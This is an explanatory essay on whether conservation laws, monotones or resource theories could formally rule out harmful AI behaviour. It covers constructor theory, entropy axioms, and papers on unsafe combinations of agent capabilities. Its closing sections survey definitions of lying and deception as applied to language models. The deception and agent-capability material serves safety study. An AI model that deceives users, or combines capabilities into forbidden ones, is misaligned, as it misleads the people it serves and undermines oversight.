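# Whether a conservation law could forbid dangerous AI behaviour

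## What a conservation law forbids, and the hope of one for AI

A conservation law is a law of physics under which the total of some measurable quantity, such as energy or electric charge, stays the same in an isolated system whatever happens inside it. Physicists use such laws to calculate what a system will do and to rule out what it can't do. For example, a physicist can reject plans for a perpetual motion machine with a thousand gears, meant to turn forever while driving a mill, without calculating the turning force on any of them. No arrangement of gears can give out energy indefinitely without taking any in.

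In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch compares two true explanations of why a perpetual motion machine fails. One is that a certain axle exerts too small a torque on a wheel, and the other is that the machine would violate a conservation law. An inventor who knows only the first explanation will change the axle and try again. The second explanation also rules out the modified machine and every later design with the same purpose.

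As with the thousand-gear machine, nobody can check a large AI system part by part. A neural network computes its output from billions of numbers set during training, and no one can tell from those numbers how it will behave in every situation. A conservation law for AI would therefore be very useful. It would identify a quantity that a system must have enough of to deceive its users or help a person build a weapon, however its designers had put it together. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a notion of safety of this kind, grounded in conserved quantities and independent of a system's architecture.

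### Conserved quantities, monotones and invariants

A conserved quantity is a number assigned to the state of an isolated system that stays constant as the system changes. Electric charge is the standard example. Sparks, chemical reactions and radioactive decays can rearrange the charges inside a sealed box, but the total stays the same. Charge also obeys a stricter, local rule, under which the amount in any region changes only when a current carries charge across the region's surface. A coulomb of charge cannot vanish at one end of a room and appear at the other, even though the total would be unchanged.

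A property can stay constant without being a conserved quantity. Deutsch gives the example of an isolated crystal. Neither the total energy of its atoms nor their arrangement changes, but only the energy is called a conserved quantity. This is because a suitable machine could rearrange the atoms without changing their total energy, whereas no machine can change that energy without taking energy from, or giving it to, something outside the crystal.

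A monotone is a number assigned to states that no permitted process can increase (or, by convention, decrease). Entropy, which measures roughly how far energy has spread out and become useless for work, is a monotone of the second sort because in an isolated system it can rise but never fall. This constraint is weaker than conservation, but it can still rule out some processes. For example, a ship's engine that drew heat from the sea and turned all of it into motion would conserve energy. But taking 100 joules of heat from water at 300 kelvin would lower the water's entropy by 100/300, or about 0.33 joules per kelvin. Nothing else in the design would gain entropy to make up for this, so total entropy would fall, which makes the engine impossible.

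A quantity is additive when its value for two things together is the sum of their separate values. Two boxes with charges of 3 and 4 units, for example, have a total charge of 7. Most conserved quantities are additive, but parity is not. Parity is a quantum property with the value +1 or −1, according to whether a system's wave function keeps or flips its sign when all three directions of space are reversed. The parity of a pair of particles is the product of their separate parities and a factor for their orbital motion. Leaving that factor aside, two particles of parity −1 make a pair of parity +1, not the −2 that addition would give. (Parity is also not always conserved, since the weak nuclear force violates it.) So a candidate law for AI need not fail merely because its quantity is not additive. Additivity makes it possible to calculate the total for a system by summing its parts, but it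 holds only under certain conditions.

Some useful laws don't involve a quantity. An invariant is a condition on states that, once true, stays true under every permitted step. In chess, for example, a bishop that starts on a light square stays on light squares for the rest of the game. Conserved quantities and monotones also yield invariants, such as "the total charge is zero" and "the entropy is at least 50". A certificate is finite evidence, checkable by a mechanical procedure, that a system has a stated property. The certificate for the bishop is that each of its moves changes the row and the column by the same number of squares, which keeps it on the same colour. Anyone can check this in a minute, and the check covers games of any length.

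In 1918 the German mathematician Emmy Noether published a theorem that explains many of the conserved quantities in physics. Roughly, if the laws governing a system stay the same under some continuous change of viewpoint, the system has a matching conserved quantity. Energy is conserved if the laws are the same today as tomorrow, momentum if they are the same here as a mile away, and angular momentum if they are the same in every direction. The symmetry belongs to the laws, not the object, so a jagged asteroid tumbling through space conserves angular momentum just as a smooth sphere would. The theorem applies to systems whose motion follows from a single quantity called the action, which generally excludes systems with friction.

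### The conservation argument

Ruling out a machine takes more than a conserved quantity. The inference has three premises, and they do different work:

1. Supply: the system starts with less of the quantity than the outcome needs, and the inflow is too small to make up the difference.
2. Monotonicity: no permitted process creates more of the quantity.
3. Necessity: every instance of the outcome needs at least a stated amount.

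Suppose the system starts with Q₀ of the quantity, at most F flows in, and the outcome needs at least N (necessity). The system never has more than Q₀ + F (monotonicity), and Q₀ + F is less than N (supply), so the outcome cannot happen. The argument's appeal is that it does not depend on how the system works inside.

A tall sealed box contains a winch, a 2 kg weight and a battery that holds 100 joules. Lifting a mass m through a height h against gravity takes an energy of mgh, so raising the weight by 10 metres would take 2 × 9.81 × 10, or about 196 joules. The winch cannot do this, because no energy enters the box. Even a perfect winch would stop at about 5.1 metres. Better pulleys or a cleverer motor would not change that limit, so we can rule out the 10-metre lift without seeing the winch's design.

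Strictly, the box runs short of energy available for work. The air around the winch holds far more than 196 joules as heat, and conservation of energy alone would allow the winch to draw on that heat to lift the weight, cooling the air. The law of entropy prevents this. The second premise therefore rests on a monotone here, since the available work in a sealed box can fall but cannot rise. A law for AI would likewise need a quantity that cannot grow, but not one that is perfectly conserved.

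Deutsch also points out that conservation of energy excludes perpetual motion only together with the fact that energy is bounded below. Without that bound, one part of a machine could supply energy to load after load while its own energy sank ever further below zero. The total would stay constant, and the machine would run forever. Electric charge has no lower bound. A box with no net charge may still contain a metal sphere carrying +1 microcoulomb, provided something else in the box carries −1, so the zero total does not guarantee that nothing inside will give a shock. Applying the argument to one part of a system therefore requires a quantity that cannot go negative, or some other limit on what the remaining parts can supply.

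The supply premise also assumes that someone knows where the system's boundary is and what crosses it. Deutsch therefore does not count a device with an external power supply as a perpetual motion machine.

In physics, the monotonicity premise has a long record of tests. Experiments in the 1920s seemed to show energy disappearing in beta decay, a form of radioactivity, because the nucleus lost more energy than the known products carried away. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an unknown particle was taking the rest, and his guess later explained other observations too. As *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014) observes, the conservation law would have been refuted if the new particle had failed its tests while a testable theory in which energy is destroyed had survived. A quantity newly defined for an AI system will have no such record, so its defenders will have to prove that the system cannot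 create more of it, or build the system so that it can't.

Neural networks obey literal conservation laws during training. A simple example is a network with two adjustable numbers, u and v, which multiplies its input x by both and returns uvx. Training adjusts u and v in whatever direction reduces the error. Under gradient flow, which idealises these adjustments as smooth motion, u changes at the rate −gv and v at the rate −gu, where g is the rate at which the error grows as the product uv grows. Both u² and v² therefore change at the rate −2guv, so their difference u² − v² stays constant throughout training. Real training moves in separate steps, so the law holds only approximately. A step of size η multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g², which is close to 1 when the steps are small.

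In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) derived laws of this sort for much larger designs, including transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They found every conservation law for a single attention layer, the component that lets a transformer relate one word to another. According to *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026), the link between symmetries and conserved quantities, familiar from Noether's theorem, is less simple in gradient flow than earlier frameworks implied, and it has been an open question whether the known symmetries account for every conserved quantity.

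These laws help determine which of many possible solutions training reaches. The two-number network shows why they fail at the third premise as a basis for forbidding behaviour. With u² − v² fixed at 3, the network can double its input (u = 2, v = 1), always return zero (u = √3, v = 0), or double the input and flip its sign (u = 2, v = −1). Any product uv is compatible with any value of u² − v², so u² − v² can be exactly and provably conserved without ruling out any behaviour of the network.

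### Constructor theory

Deutsch's comparison of the two explanations is part of a larger proposal called constructor theory. Physics usually starts from an initial state and laws of motion and works out what happens next. Constructor theory would instead start from statements about which transformations can be brought about and which cannot. Its basic principle, set out in *Constructor Theory of Information*, is that all other laws of physics can be expressed as such statements, with an explanation of why each transformation is possible or impossible.

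In constructor theory, a task is a set of transformations, each from an input state to an output state of some physical system. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, such as a catalyst, a heat engine or (approximately) a factory. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and how durably a constructor could perform it. Otherwise it is impossible. A constructor must remain a constructor after every run, so a machine whose battery gives out on the hundredth run was not a constructor after the ninety-ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier run, so the machine never was a constructor. Counting the charged battery among the things the machine uses up avoids this result.

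Chemistry already has laws of this kind. A chemical equation has to balance whatever catalyst drives the reaction, so a chemist can reject a proposed reaction without asking about the catalyst. Deutsch wants to state conservation laws in general this way, so that every task that would change the total amount of a conserved quantity in the systems it acts on is impossible. This covers both additive and non-additive quantities. It also needs no separate condition setting a lower limit on the quantity, because a machine whose own amount of it keeps falling does not stay the same machine for its user. Less intuitively, two impossible tasks can make a possible one when performed together. Creating 5 joules in one body and destroying 5 joules in another are each forbidden, but doing both at once is an ordinary transfer of energy.

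*Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) describes the theory's principles as newly conjectured and explains that experiments test them indirectly, either by testing theories that comply with them or by achieving a task they rule out. Experiments so far include demonstrations of a form of irreversibility in which a task is possible but its reverse is not, even though the underlying laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Deutsch's account of ordinary physics is also open to challenge, because physicists reasoned from impossibilities long before anyone proposed to make them fundamental. The Pauli exclusion principle, for example, which forbids two electrons from sharing a quantum state, makes no reference to an initial state and predates constructor theory by most of a century.

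Resource theories, a family of methods from quantum physics, offer a less ambitious approach. They take the known laws of motion as given and derive what can and cannot be done under them. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) contrasts this with constructor theory, which has laws of its own that its proponents conjecture to be deeper than the laws of motion. The less ambitious approach seems the natural one for AI, because engineers wrote the rules by which a network trains and runs but don't know their consequences.

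### An attempt to carry the idea over to AI

On 29 November 2022, A.H. published *Is Constructor Theory a useful tool for AI alignment?* on LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place. A.H. had spent a few months thinking about whether constructor theory could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

The hope for a conservation law in AI came from an analogy with physics. Physicists can dismiss a perpetual motion machine with a billion gears without solving a billion equations. Alignment researchers face networks with billions of parameters, and they too want to know what a system could do, including in situations that never came up in training. The properties they worry about, such as deceptiveness, are not visible in a list of parameters. A.H. borrows an illustration from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined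 a computer made of dominoes, arranged so that a certain domino falls only if the computation finds a divisor of 641. The domino stays up because 641 is prime. This is a better explanation than tracing every collision in the chain, and it would serve equally well for a computer made of transistors. A similar explanation of why an AI system will never deceive anyone would be very valuable.

To see what a conservation law for AI might involve, A.H. built about the simplest learning system possible, a straight line fitted to data. The input x and the output y both lie between 0 and 1, and any output above 0.95 counts as a disaster. In the training data, y is roughly equal to x, and x is always below 0.9. Ordinary training finds the line y = Wx + b, with W close to 1 and b close to 0. This line produces no disasters on the training data or on fresh test data from the same range, so a developer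 might well conclude that it was safe. But an input of 0.99 gives an output of about 0.99, which is a disaster.

Requiring W + b to stay below 0.95 rules out the disaster in advance. A rising line is highest at x = 1, where the output is W + b, so no input can push the output over the limit. (A falling line is highest at x = 0, where the output is b, so b would have to stay below 0.95 as well.) Training under this restriction gives W of about 0.9 and b of about 0.04. The new line is less accurate, about 0.04 too high at x = 0 and 0.05 too low at x = 0.9, where the old one was nearly exact. But adding two numbers is now enough to confirm that the output stays under the limit for every input the system could receive.

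A.H. nevertheless gave the project up. The example works because someone had already turned "disaster" into "an output above 0.95". Forbidden engines can be defined in a similar way, because although they come in endless varieties, they all share one feature that a physicist can write down, such as turning heat entirely into work in a repeating cycle. The bad outcomes people fear from AI are subtle and various, and A.H. could find no feature common to them all that anyone knows how to state mathematically. If somebody did find one, most of the alignment problem would be solved without any help from constructor theory. The essay adds a more practical objection, that constructor theory has few general theorems to borrow and none that leads from a forbidden outcome to the right restriction on a system's parameters. That step is obvious for a straight line, but it may not be achievable for a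 large network even when the forbidden outcome is well defined.

IA.H. acknowledges being new to alignment research, and a few months of unsuccessful searching does not show that there is nothing to find.

 

The essay also looked for a feature that defines every bad outcome, which is more than the conservation argument requires. The argument requires only an ingredient that every instance of one bad outcome uses up. Ordinary fires, for example, start in many ways but all need oxygen, so a storeroom filled with nitrogen will not burn even if nobody has listed the causes of fire. The nitrogen would also suffocate anyone working there. For deception or help with a weapon, where the same words can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another, it is an open question whether such an ingredient exists, and whether anyone could keep it scarce without also stopping useful work.

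## When danger could be measured by one additive number

Oxygen is easy to ration because amounts of it are additive, so an inspector can check each storeroom separately and add the results. Radiation protection measures danger in the same way. Safety officers weight each kind of radiation by the damage it does (alpha particles count 20 times as much as the same dose of gamma rays), add up a worker's exposures, and keep the total below a limit. With a similar number for AI, a developer could score every tool, document and skill that a system offers its users and keep the total low. Such a score can exist only if dangerous abilities combine in a way that a sum can represent.

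### Resource theories

A resource theory describes things by what people can turn them into. Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014), in *A mathematical theory of resources*, build one from a set of things, a way of combining any two of them, and an order recording which things convert to which others by permitted steps. The order must obey some simple rules. Everything converts to itself, since one can leave it alone. If a converts to b and b converts to c, then a converts to c. If a converts to b and c converts to d, then a and c together convert to b and d together.

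Fritz (2015), in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, gives chemistry as an example. The things being converted are collections of molecules, and two molecules of hydrogen combined with one of oxygen convert to two of water. A monotone assigns each thing a a number M(a), with M(a) ≥ M(b) whenever a converts to b. Fritz calls a monotone a conservation law if its negative is also a monotone, because conversion then leaves the number unchanged. The count of hydrogen atoms is a conservation law.

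Coecke and colleagues illustrate two kinds of monotone with a simple theory of food. A pair of numbers describes the food, so (3, 4) means 3 apples and 4 bananas, and the only permitted step is to eat some. An additive monotone gives each fruit a price and adds up the prices. At 2 coins per apple and 3 per banana, (3, 4) is worth 3 × 2 + 4 × 3, or 18 coins. A supremal monotone instead gives a combination the larger of its parts' values, so that M(a + b) = max(M(a), M(b)). With the same prices, (3, 4) would be worth 3 coins, the price of a single banana.

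That way of valuing things is natural for skill, though strange for fruit. In a second example from the same paper, the two numbers are a person's proficiency in arithmetic and biology, and a group's level in each subject is that of its best member. Someone at (5, 1) and someone at (2, 4) make a group at (5, 4), and adding another person at (5, 1) changes nothing. In both theories, one pair of numbers converts to another exactly when neither number goes up, so the theories order the pairs in the same way and differ only in how things combine.

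Some dangerous things add up as fruit does. Two barrels of poison, for example, can harm more people than one. Skill at writing convincing lies is more like proficiency, which doesn't add up this way, at least until the number of liars matters more than their skill. For things that do add up, an additive monotone also limits how much can be produced from a given stock. If a is worth 12 and b is worth 5, then a large stock of a yields on average at most 12/5, or 2.4, copies of b for each copy of a.

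The order also depends on which steps are free. *Resource Theories as Quantale Modules* (Gonda, 2021) gives an example from quantum physics, where two people each hold one of a pair of entangled particles (particles whose measurements agree in ways that no ordinary shared information could explain). Physicists rank such pairs by which ones can be converted into which others, and the ranking changes depending on whether the two people may send each other ordinary messages or may only share random numbers in advance. A danger score would depend on similar choices. For example, a recipe for a poison is very useful to someone without a library but adds nothing for someone who can already look it up.

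### How entropy comes to be additive

Entropy is the best-known case in which one additive number determines what is possible. Lieb and Yngvason (1997), in *A Guide to Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, derive it from an order on states, without first defining heat or temperature. In their order, state Y is accessible from state X if any machinery can change X into Y and return to its own initial state, with no other change except that a weight has risen or fallen. For example, hydrogen behind a piston can expand explosively into a larger volume. Using the weight to push the piston back restores the volume but leaves the gas with more energy than it had at first, so the original state is not accessible from the expanded one.

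The order has to satisfy six axioms, which Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, restates in much the same form:

1. Reflexivity: every state is accessible from itself.
2. Transitivity: if Y is accessible from X, and Z from Y, then Z is accessible from X.
3. Consistency: if X leads to X′ and Y leads to Y′, then X and Y side by side lead to X′ and Y′ side by side.
4. Scaling: if X leads to Y, then half of X leads to half of Y, and the same goes for any other multiple.
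5. Splitting and recombination: a kilogram of gas is equivalent to two half-kilograms in the same condition, and so on for other fractions.
6. Stability: if X leads to Y with the help of arbitrarily small amounts of something else, then X leads to Y without them.

The comparison hypothesis is the further assumption that, of any two states of a system, at least one is accessible from the other. If this holds for a system and for every collection of larger and smaller copies of it, the six axioms are equivalent to the existence of an additive entropy. One collection of states is then accessible from another containing the same total amount of material exactly when the total entropy does not fall. The entropy is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point. Lieb and Yngvason's longer treatment, *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, stresses that the axioms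 and the hypothesis are exactly what an entropy function requires.

The proof includes a way to measure entropy. It uses two reference states, X₀ and X₁, chosen so that X₁ is accessible from X₀ but X₀ is not accessible from X₁. To measure the entropy of 100 grams of material in state X, we consider another 100 grams of the material, partly in X₁ and the rest in X₀, and find the largest amount in X₁ for which X is still accessible from the combination. If that amount is 30 grams, the entropy of X is 0.3 on this scale. The method requires that we can divide the material freely and compare any such combination with X.

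Lieb and Yngvason consider it startling that entropy is additive. When two systems interact, one can undergo a change it could never undergo alone, provided the other changes enough to make up for it. Adding numbers measured on each system separately is enough to determine which joint changes are possible, without knowing how the two interact. They also suggest that an ingenious reader might apply the same logical structure to another field.

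### Testing the axioms on danger

To try the axioms on AI, we can define a state as everything available to a person using an AI system, including the system's abilities, the person's skills, and any tools and materials. One state is accessible from another if the person can move from the second to the first by permitted steps. Danger would then fall as entropy rises, since the most dangerous states are those that lead to the most others. *Smooth entropy in axiomatic thermodynamics* (2018) similarly treats resources with lower entropy as more valuable.

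The first three axioms are easy to satisfy. People can leave things alone, do one thing after another, or do two things side by side unless both need the same laboratory. According to *Smooth entropy in axiomatic thermodynamics*, the first four axioms hold for any order defined by processes that can run in sequence or in parallel and that respect scaling. The scaling condition is the difficult one. *Recent Progress in the Definition of Thermodynamic Entropy* (2014) identifies the axioms about scaled copies as the ones that limit where the theory applies, and Lieb and Yngvason consider their theory unsuitable for single atoms and for stars.

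A kilogram of poison can be divided in half, but it is not obvious that a deception can. Suppose a chatbot persuades a buyer that a car has never been in an accident. Half of its message might end before the lie. Halving the chance of success doesn't work either, because two independent attempts that each have a 50% chance of fooling the buyer will both fail a quarter of the time, so they are not equivalent to one attempt that is certain to succeed. Halving the audience works better. A fraud that deceives 10,000 people can be split into two that deceive 5,000 each, and so on down to a single victim. So mass fraud may have something like an additive measure even if a single lie has none, just as a gas has an entropy in Lieb and Yngvason's theory and a single atom does not.

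Stability means that adding a tiny amount of something, such as a grain of dust, doesn't change what is possible. Information can violate this condition, since an eight-character password takes up about eight bytes and may open a database of a trillion bytes. Fritz uses the term "seed" for a small amount of something that makes a conversion possible, and has to extend the order to allow for seeds before proving some of the main theorems.

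The comparison hypothesis is the hardest to satisfy. Even in thermodynamics, two states are comparable only if they contain the same chemical elements in the same amounts. For instance, 2 grams of hydrogen with 16 grams of oxygen are comparable with 18 grams of water, but not with 11 grams. Neither the ability to forge a bank's letters nor the ability to pick its locks can be converted into the other, so the order does not rank them. Someone could still put a price on each, as with apples and bananas, but many price lists are consistent with the same order, and they rank mixtures differently. Radiation doses avoid the problem because officials have agreed on the weights. Fritz describes the condition for an essentially unique price for everything as "an extremely strong requirement", and gives the example of lead, which is useful in batteries and also toxic.

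Some of the theory still holds when the axioms fail. Korbel explains that a state out of equilibrium may have no unique entropy, but a lower and an upper entropy still limit how it can change to and from equilibrium states. For systems that do not scale, physicists can use an auxiliary system called an entropy meter as a standard of comparison. A meter for danger might use hours of expert work, which can be divided, and measure how many hours an ability saves someone attempting a particular crime. But hours saved on forgery do not help with burglary, and two abilities together may save far more than the sum of what each saves alone.

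### Three short derivations

Three derivations make the difficulty more precise. They are new here, although the first two have close counterparts in Coecke and colleagues.

The claim that no invariant can capture harm is, as stated, false for any harm that corresponds to a definite set of states. Give a state a score of 1 if some sequence of permitted steps leads from it to the harm, and 0 if none does. If a permitted step leads from s to t and t scores 1, then s also scores 1, because the harm can be reached from s through t. So no permitted step can raise the score. The score is therefore a monotone, and "the score is 0" is an invariant. The harmful states themselves score 1, so the necessity premise also holds.

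This makes the conservation argument valid for every well-defined harm, but useless in this form, because finding a system's score requires already knowing whether it can reach the harm. Coecke and colleagues use the same construction to show that every resource theory has a complete family of monotones, one for each resource, which together determine which resources can be converted into which others. They add that the only interesting question is whether a smaller family would be enough. Since a monotone exists for every well-defined harm, the dispute about AI is likewise whether there is an additive one, or at least one that people can calculate without first solving the original problem.

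The second derivation concerns copying. If copying x is free, then x converts to x + x, so a monotone M must satisfy M(x + x) ≤ M(x). If M is also additive, this becomes 2M(x) ≤ M(x), so M(x) ≤ 0. A recipe that anyone can copy freely therefore cannot have a positive score on any such scale, however much harm it could do. If each copy uses up a blank sheet of paper, the same steps give M(x) ≤ M(blank sheet), so the recipe cannot score higher than the paper.

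Teaching causes the same problem. Suppose a teacher turns a novice into an expert and forgets nothing by doing so. An additive monotone must satisfy M(novice) + M(teacher) ≥ M(expert) + M(teacher). The teacher's term cancels, so the expert cannot score higher than the novice. In resource theories, the teacher is a catalyst, which makes a conversion possible without being used up. An AI system that answers questions and remains unchanged is also a catalyst, so an additive score would miss everything its users learned from it.

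Copyable knowledge therefore cannot be a conserved good. A supremal monotone copes better, because the larger of M(x) and M(x) is still M(x). "Nobody in this group is above level 3 in biology" stays true however often the members share their notes, though not if they make a discovery. (Privacy budgets do add up, but they count new disclosures about a secret, not copies of old ones.)

The third derivation concerns ingredients that are dangerous only in combination. In a cupboard, two bottles of bleach are safe, and so are two bottles of ammonia, but one of each is unsafe because the two produce a toxic gas if they mix. Let a bottle of bleach score a and a bottle of ammonia score b, and suppose that a cupboard is safe exactly when its total is below a limit T. Then 2a < T and 2b < T. Adding these and dividing by two gives a + b < T, which would make the mixed pair safe, so no choice of scores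 and limit is correct for all three pairs.

The smaller of the two bottle counts separates the safe cupboards from the unsafe ones, but it is not additive. A cupboard with two bottles of bleach scores 0, and so does one with two bottles of ammonia, but their combined contents score 2.

The conservation argument still works, however, because limiting one ingredient that the harm requires is enough. Suppose each bottle of ammonia scores 1, each bottle of bleach scores 0, and the total must stay below 1. This score is additive, and the limit prevents that gas from forming. But the rule also bans two bottles of ammonia, which were safe. Bleach also gives off a toxic gas with acidic cleaners, so banning bleach would prevent both reactions, whereas banning ammonia prevents only one. Controls on dangerous materials rely on the same principle.

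### Safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) studies dangerous combinations of capabilities in AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. In the paper's model, each rule lists capabilities that together unlock others. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything an agent can reach from that set by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing on a fixed list of forbidden capabilities.

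The central theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe when combined. The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and u₁ and u₂ together unlock it. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but two such agents can reach f together. This could not happen if every rule had a single prerequisite, because one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could. Spera concludes that checking components one at a time cannot guarantee that the whole is safe.

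Neither kind of monotone from the food and proficiency examples can handle this case. Having u₁ twice is no better than having it once, so an additive monotone would have to score it zero, as with a freely copied recipe. A supremal monotone would give the pair the higher of the two agents' scores, so the pair would score the same as a safe agent.

Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found at least one joint prerequisite in 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). In an invented example of such a prerequisite, a travel-booking agent can book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa check. The figure measures how often tools depend on one another, and Spera acknowledges that it does not show that any safety incident occurred. It also depends partly on an automated rule for identifying dependencies, which two people checked on a tenth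 of the tasks. A single team processed both collections, and tests on two more were still pending.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logicians knew decades ago that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine privileges that are harmless separately. Spera presents the application to AI agents as new. Spera also has a commercial interest in the work, through an affiliation with the company Minerva CQ and a provisional patent on the methods. None of this affects the three-capability proof, which is short enough to check by hand.

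Another theorem in the paper fails on the same example. It states that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, so a new capability never unlocks more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one. But adding u₂ alone gives only u₂, while adding it after u₁ gives both u₂ and f. The paper uses this theorem to prove a guarantee for a method of choosing which capabilities to acquire, so that proof fails too.

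### Computing safety when the rules are known

Spera's second paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), translates the model into Datalog, a database language made up of if-then rules. The translation works in both directions and uses only the simplest part of the language, in which rules contain no variables. Each capability becomes a statement such as "the agent has u₁". The theorem about safe agents then reduces to a single rule, p₁ ∧ p₂ ⇒ q, which means that q follows from p₁ and p₂ together but not from either alone. In this part of Datalog, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so an extra capability can make a safe set unsafe but cannot make an unsafe set safe. The model therefore cannot represent a monitoring tool that makes the other tools safe.

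The second paper also reports the 42.6% figure, but attributes it to sessions in a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities, whereas the first attributes it to the two public collections. This discrepancy is another reason to wait for a replication before relying on the number.

More encouragingly, the translation also makes it easy to see that a computer can quickly decide whether any set of capabilities is safe, once someone has written down all the rules. The computer applies the rules until nothing new appears, then checks the result for forbidden items. The number of steps grows in proportion to the total length of the rules. With 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules of up to five prerequisites each, the check takes on the order of 51,000 elementary steps.

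If the set is safe, its closure, C, also serves as a certificate. Anyone can check that C includes the starting capabilities, that it contains nothing forbidden, and that no rule leads out of it. "Everything the agents can do is in C" is then an invariant.

Checking each agent separately cannot show that a team is safe, but a developer can check the team directly. In one of Spera's examples, a billing agent has capabilities 1 to 5 and a payment agent has 1, 2 and 10. Each agent is safe alone. Capabilities 3 and 10 together unlock capability 12, which a security standard for payment cards forbids. Merging the two lists and running the check once reveals the problem.

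Spera also suggests listing in advance all the minimal unsafe sets, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if they lose any one member. To check a team, one would then search its combined capabilities for a set on the list. But the list can be extremely long. Suppose a harm needs 20 parts and each part has two interchangeable sources. Just 41 rules describe the situation, two for each part and one for assembling them, but there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, minimal unsafe sets made up only of sources.

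The definition gives a fast way to decide whether a given set belongs on the list. It takes one closure check on the whole set and one more with each member left out, so a set of 20 needs only 21 checks. Yet Spera also classes this problem as coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast solution. The difficulty lies in the length of the list.

All of these methods need a complete set of rules and a fixed list of forbidden capabilities. Engineers can write both down for a payment system because they designed the tools. Spera acknowledges that the model does not directly cover capabilities whose meaning depends on context. For example, "send an email" would be a single capability in the model, whether the email contained an invoice or false information.

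## What kind of property deception and weapons assistance are

Whether an email is misleading depends on what its words mean and on what is true. Researchers often call such properties semantic, but they use the word in three senses, which raise different problems for proving that a system is safe.

### Three senses of "semantic"

In the theory of programming, a property is semantic if it depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, regardless of how its code is written. An example is "Never outputs a number above 0.95", the rule for A.H.'s straight line. Such properties can be very hard to establish (Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding them from a program's code), but stating them requires no knowledge of language or the world.

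The property "never insults the reader" is semantic in the ordinary sense, because it depends on what words mean. An insult can be in any language and use only polite words, so nobody has a formula that picks out every insulting string of letters.

The word "property" also covers properties that depend on facts outside the system, such as "never gives a wrong departure time". A chatbot that tells passengers their train leaves at 9:15 may have this property until the railway changes its timetable. The chatbot then loses the property, although its code, its behaviour and the meaning of its words have not changed. Better proof methods might establish a limit on the chatbot's output, but no proof about the chatbot alone could show that a train will leave at 9:15.

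*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, records a consensus that the harm from an unsafe action depends on its context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. According to the report, formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, often cannot handle semantic properties because they typically have no analytical form. The report leaves open what language could express safety requirements that depend on context.

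### What counts as deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The definition therefore refers to the minds of two people and to a fact about the world.

Logicians have tried to make such definitions exact. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews attempts that use modal logic, which here adds symbols for belief, intention and communication to ordinary logic. Let i be the speaker, j the listener and p a claim. The definition of lying that Heidenreich rates highest is

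Cᵢⱼp ∧ Bᵢ¬p ∧ IᵢBⱼp

In words, i tells j that p, believes that p is false, and intends j to believe p. The formula doesn't require p to be false or j to be fooled, so an estate agent who praises a poor floor to a skilled carpenter is lying even if the carpenter sees through it. Deception, by contrast, requires the listener to end up believing p because of evidence the deceiver supplied. That evidence need not be a statement, so an inexperienced agent can deceive a customer by dressing like an expert.

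Three hard cases show that little of this is visible in the words themselves. In the first, the estate agent says that a flat has recently been renovated and believes it, but it is false. The buyer believes it too, yet on the traditional definition the agent has not deceived anyone, even though a dishonest agent could have used exactly the same words. Some philosophers disagree and allow that people can deceive by mistake.

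In the second case, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she has not seen him, Mary has deceived him without saying anything false. Philosophers call such a statement a palter.

The third case is a lie in a novel. When a fictional murderer claims to have been in Paris, the novelist does not deceive readers, because the novelist does not intend them to believe the claim. But the encyclopedia also describes a novelist who wants readers to take an invented story for a true one disguised as fiction. That novelist would be trying to deceive readers, even if the text were the same.

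Whether a statement deceives can also depend on facts outside the speaker's words and thoughts. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta believes the comrade is with his cousins but tells the guards he is in the cemetery, where, by coincidence, the comrade has gone. Ibbieta has lied, but he has not deceived the guards about where the man is, because the belief he gave them is true. If the comrade had stayed with his cousins, the same words spoken with the same intention would have deceived the guards.

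### Beliefs and intentions in a language model

It is unclear whether AI systems have intentions, so some researchers define deception without referring to intent. *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, borrows from the study of animal signals. It calls a signal deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, the response is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief does not match the sender's.

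The later survey presents its definition as a way to avoid attributing intentions to a model. Yet the last condition still requires the sender to believe something, so a researcher would have to find out what a model believes. The definition also changes the verdict on Ibbieta to deception, because the guards came to believe something he did not believe, they acted on it reasonably, and he went free.

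Other researchers keep the mental terms. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, so an unsuccessful attempt would count. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) calls the broad definition from 2023 useful for classifying risks but too coarse to settle whether deception explains why a model chose a particular output.

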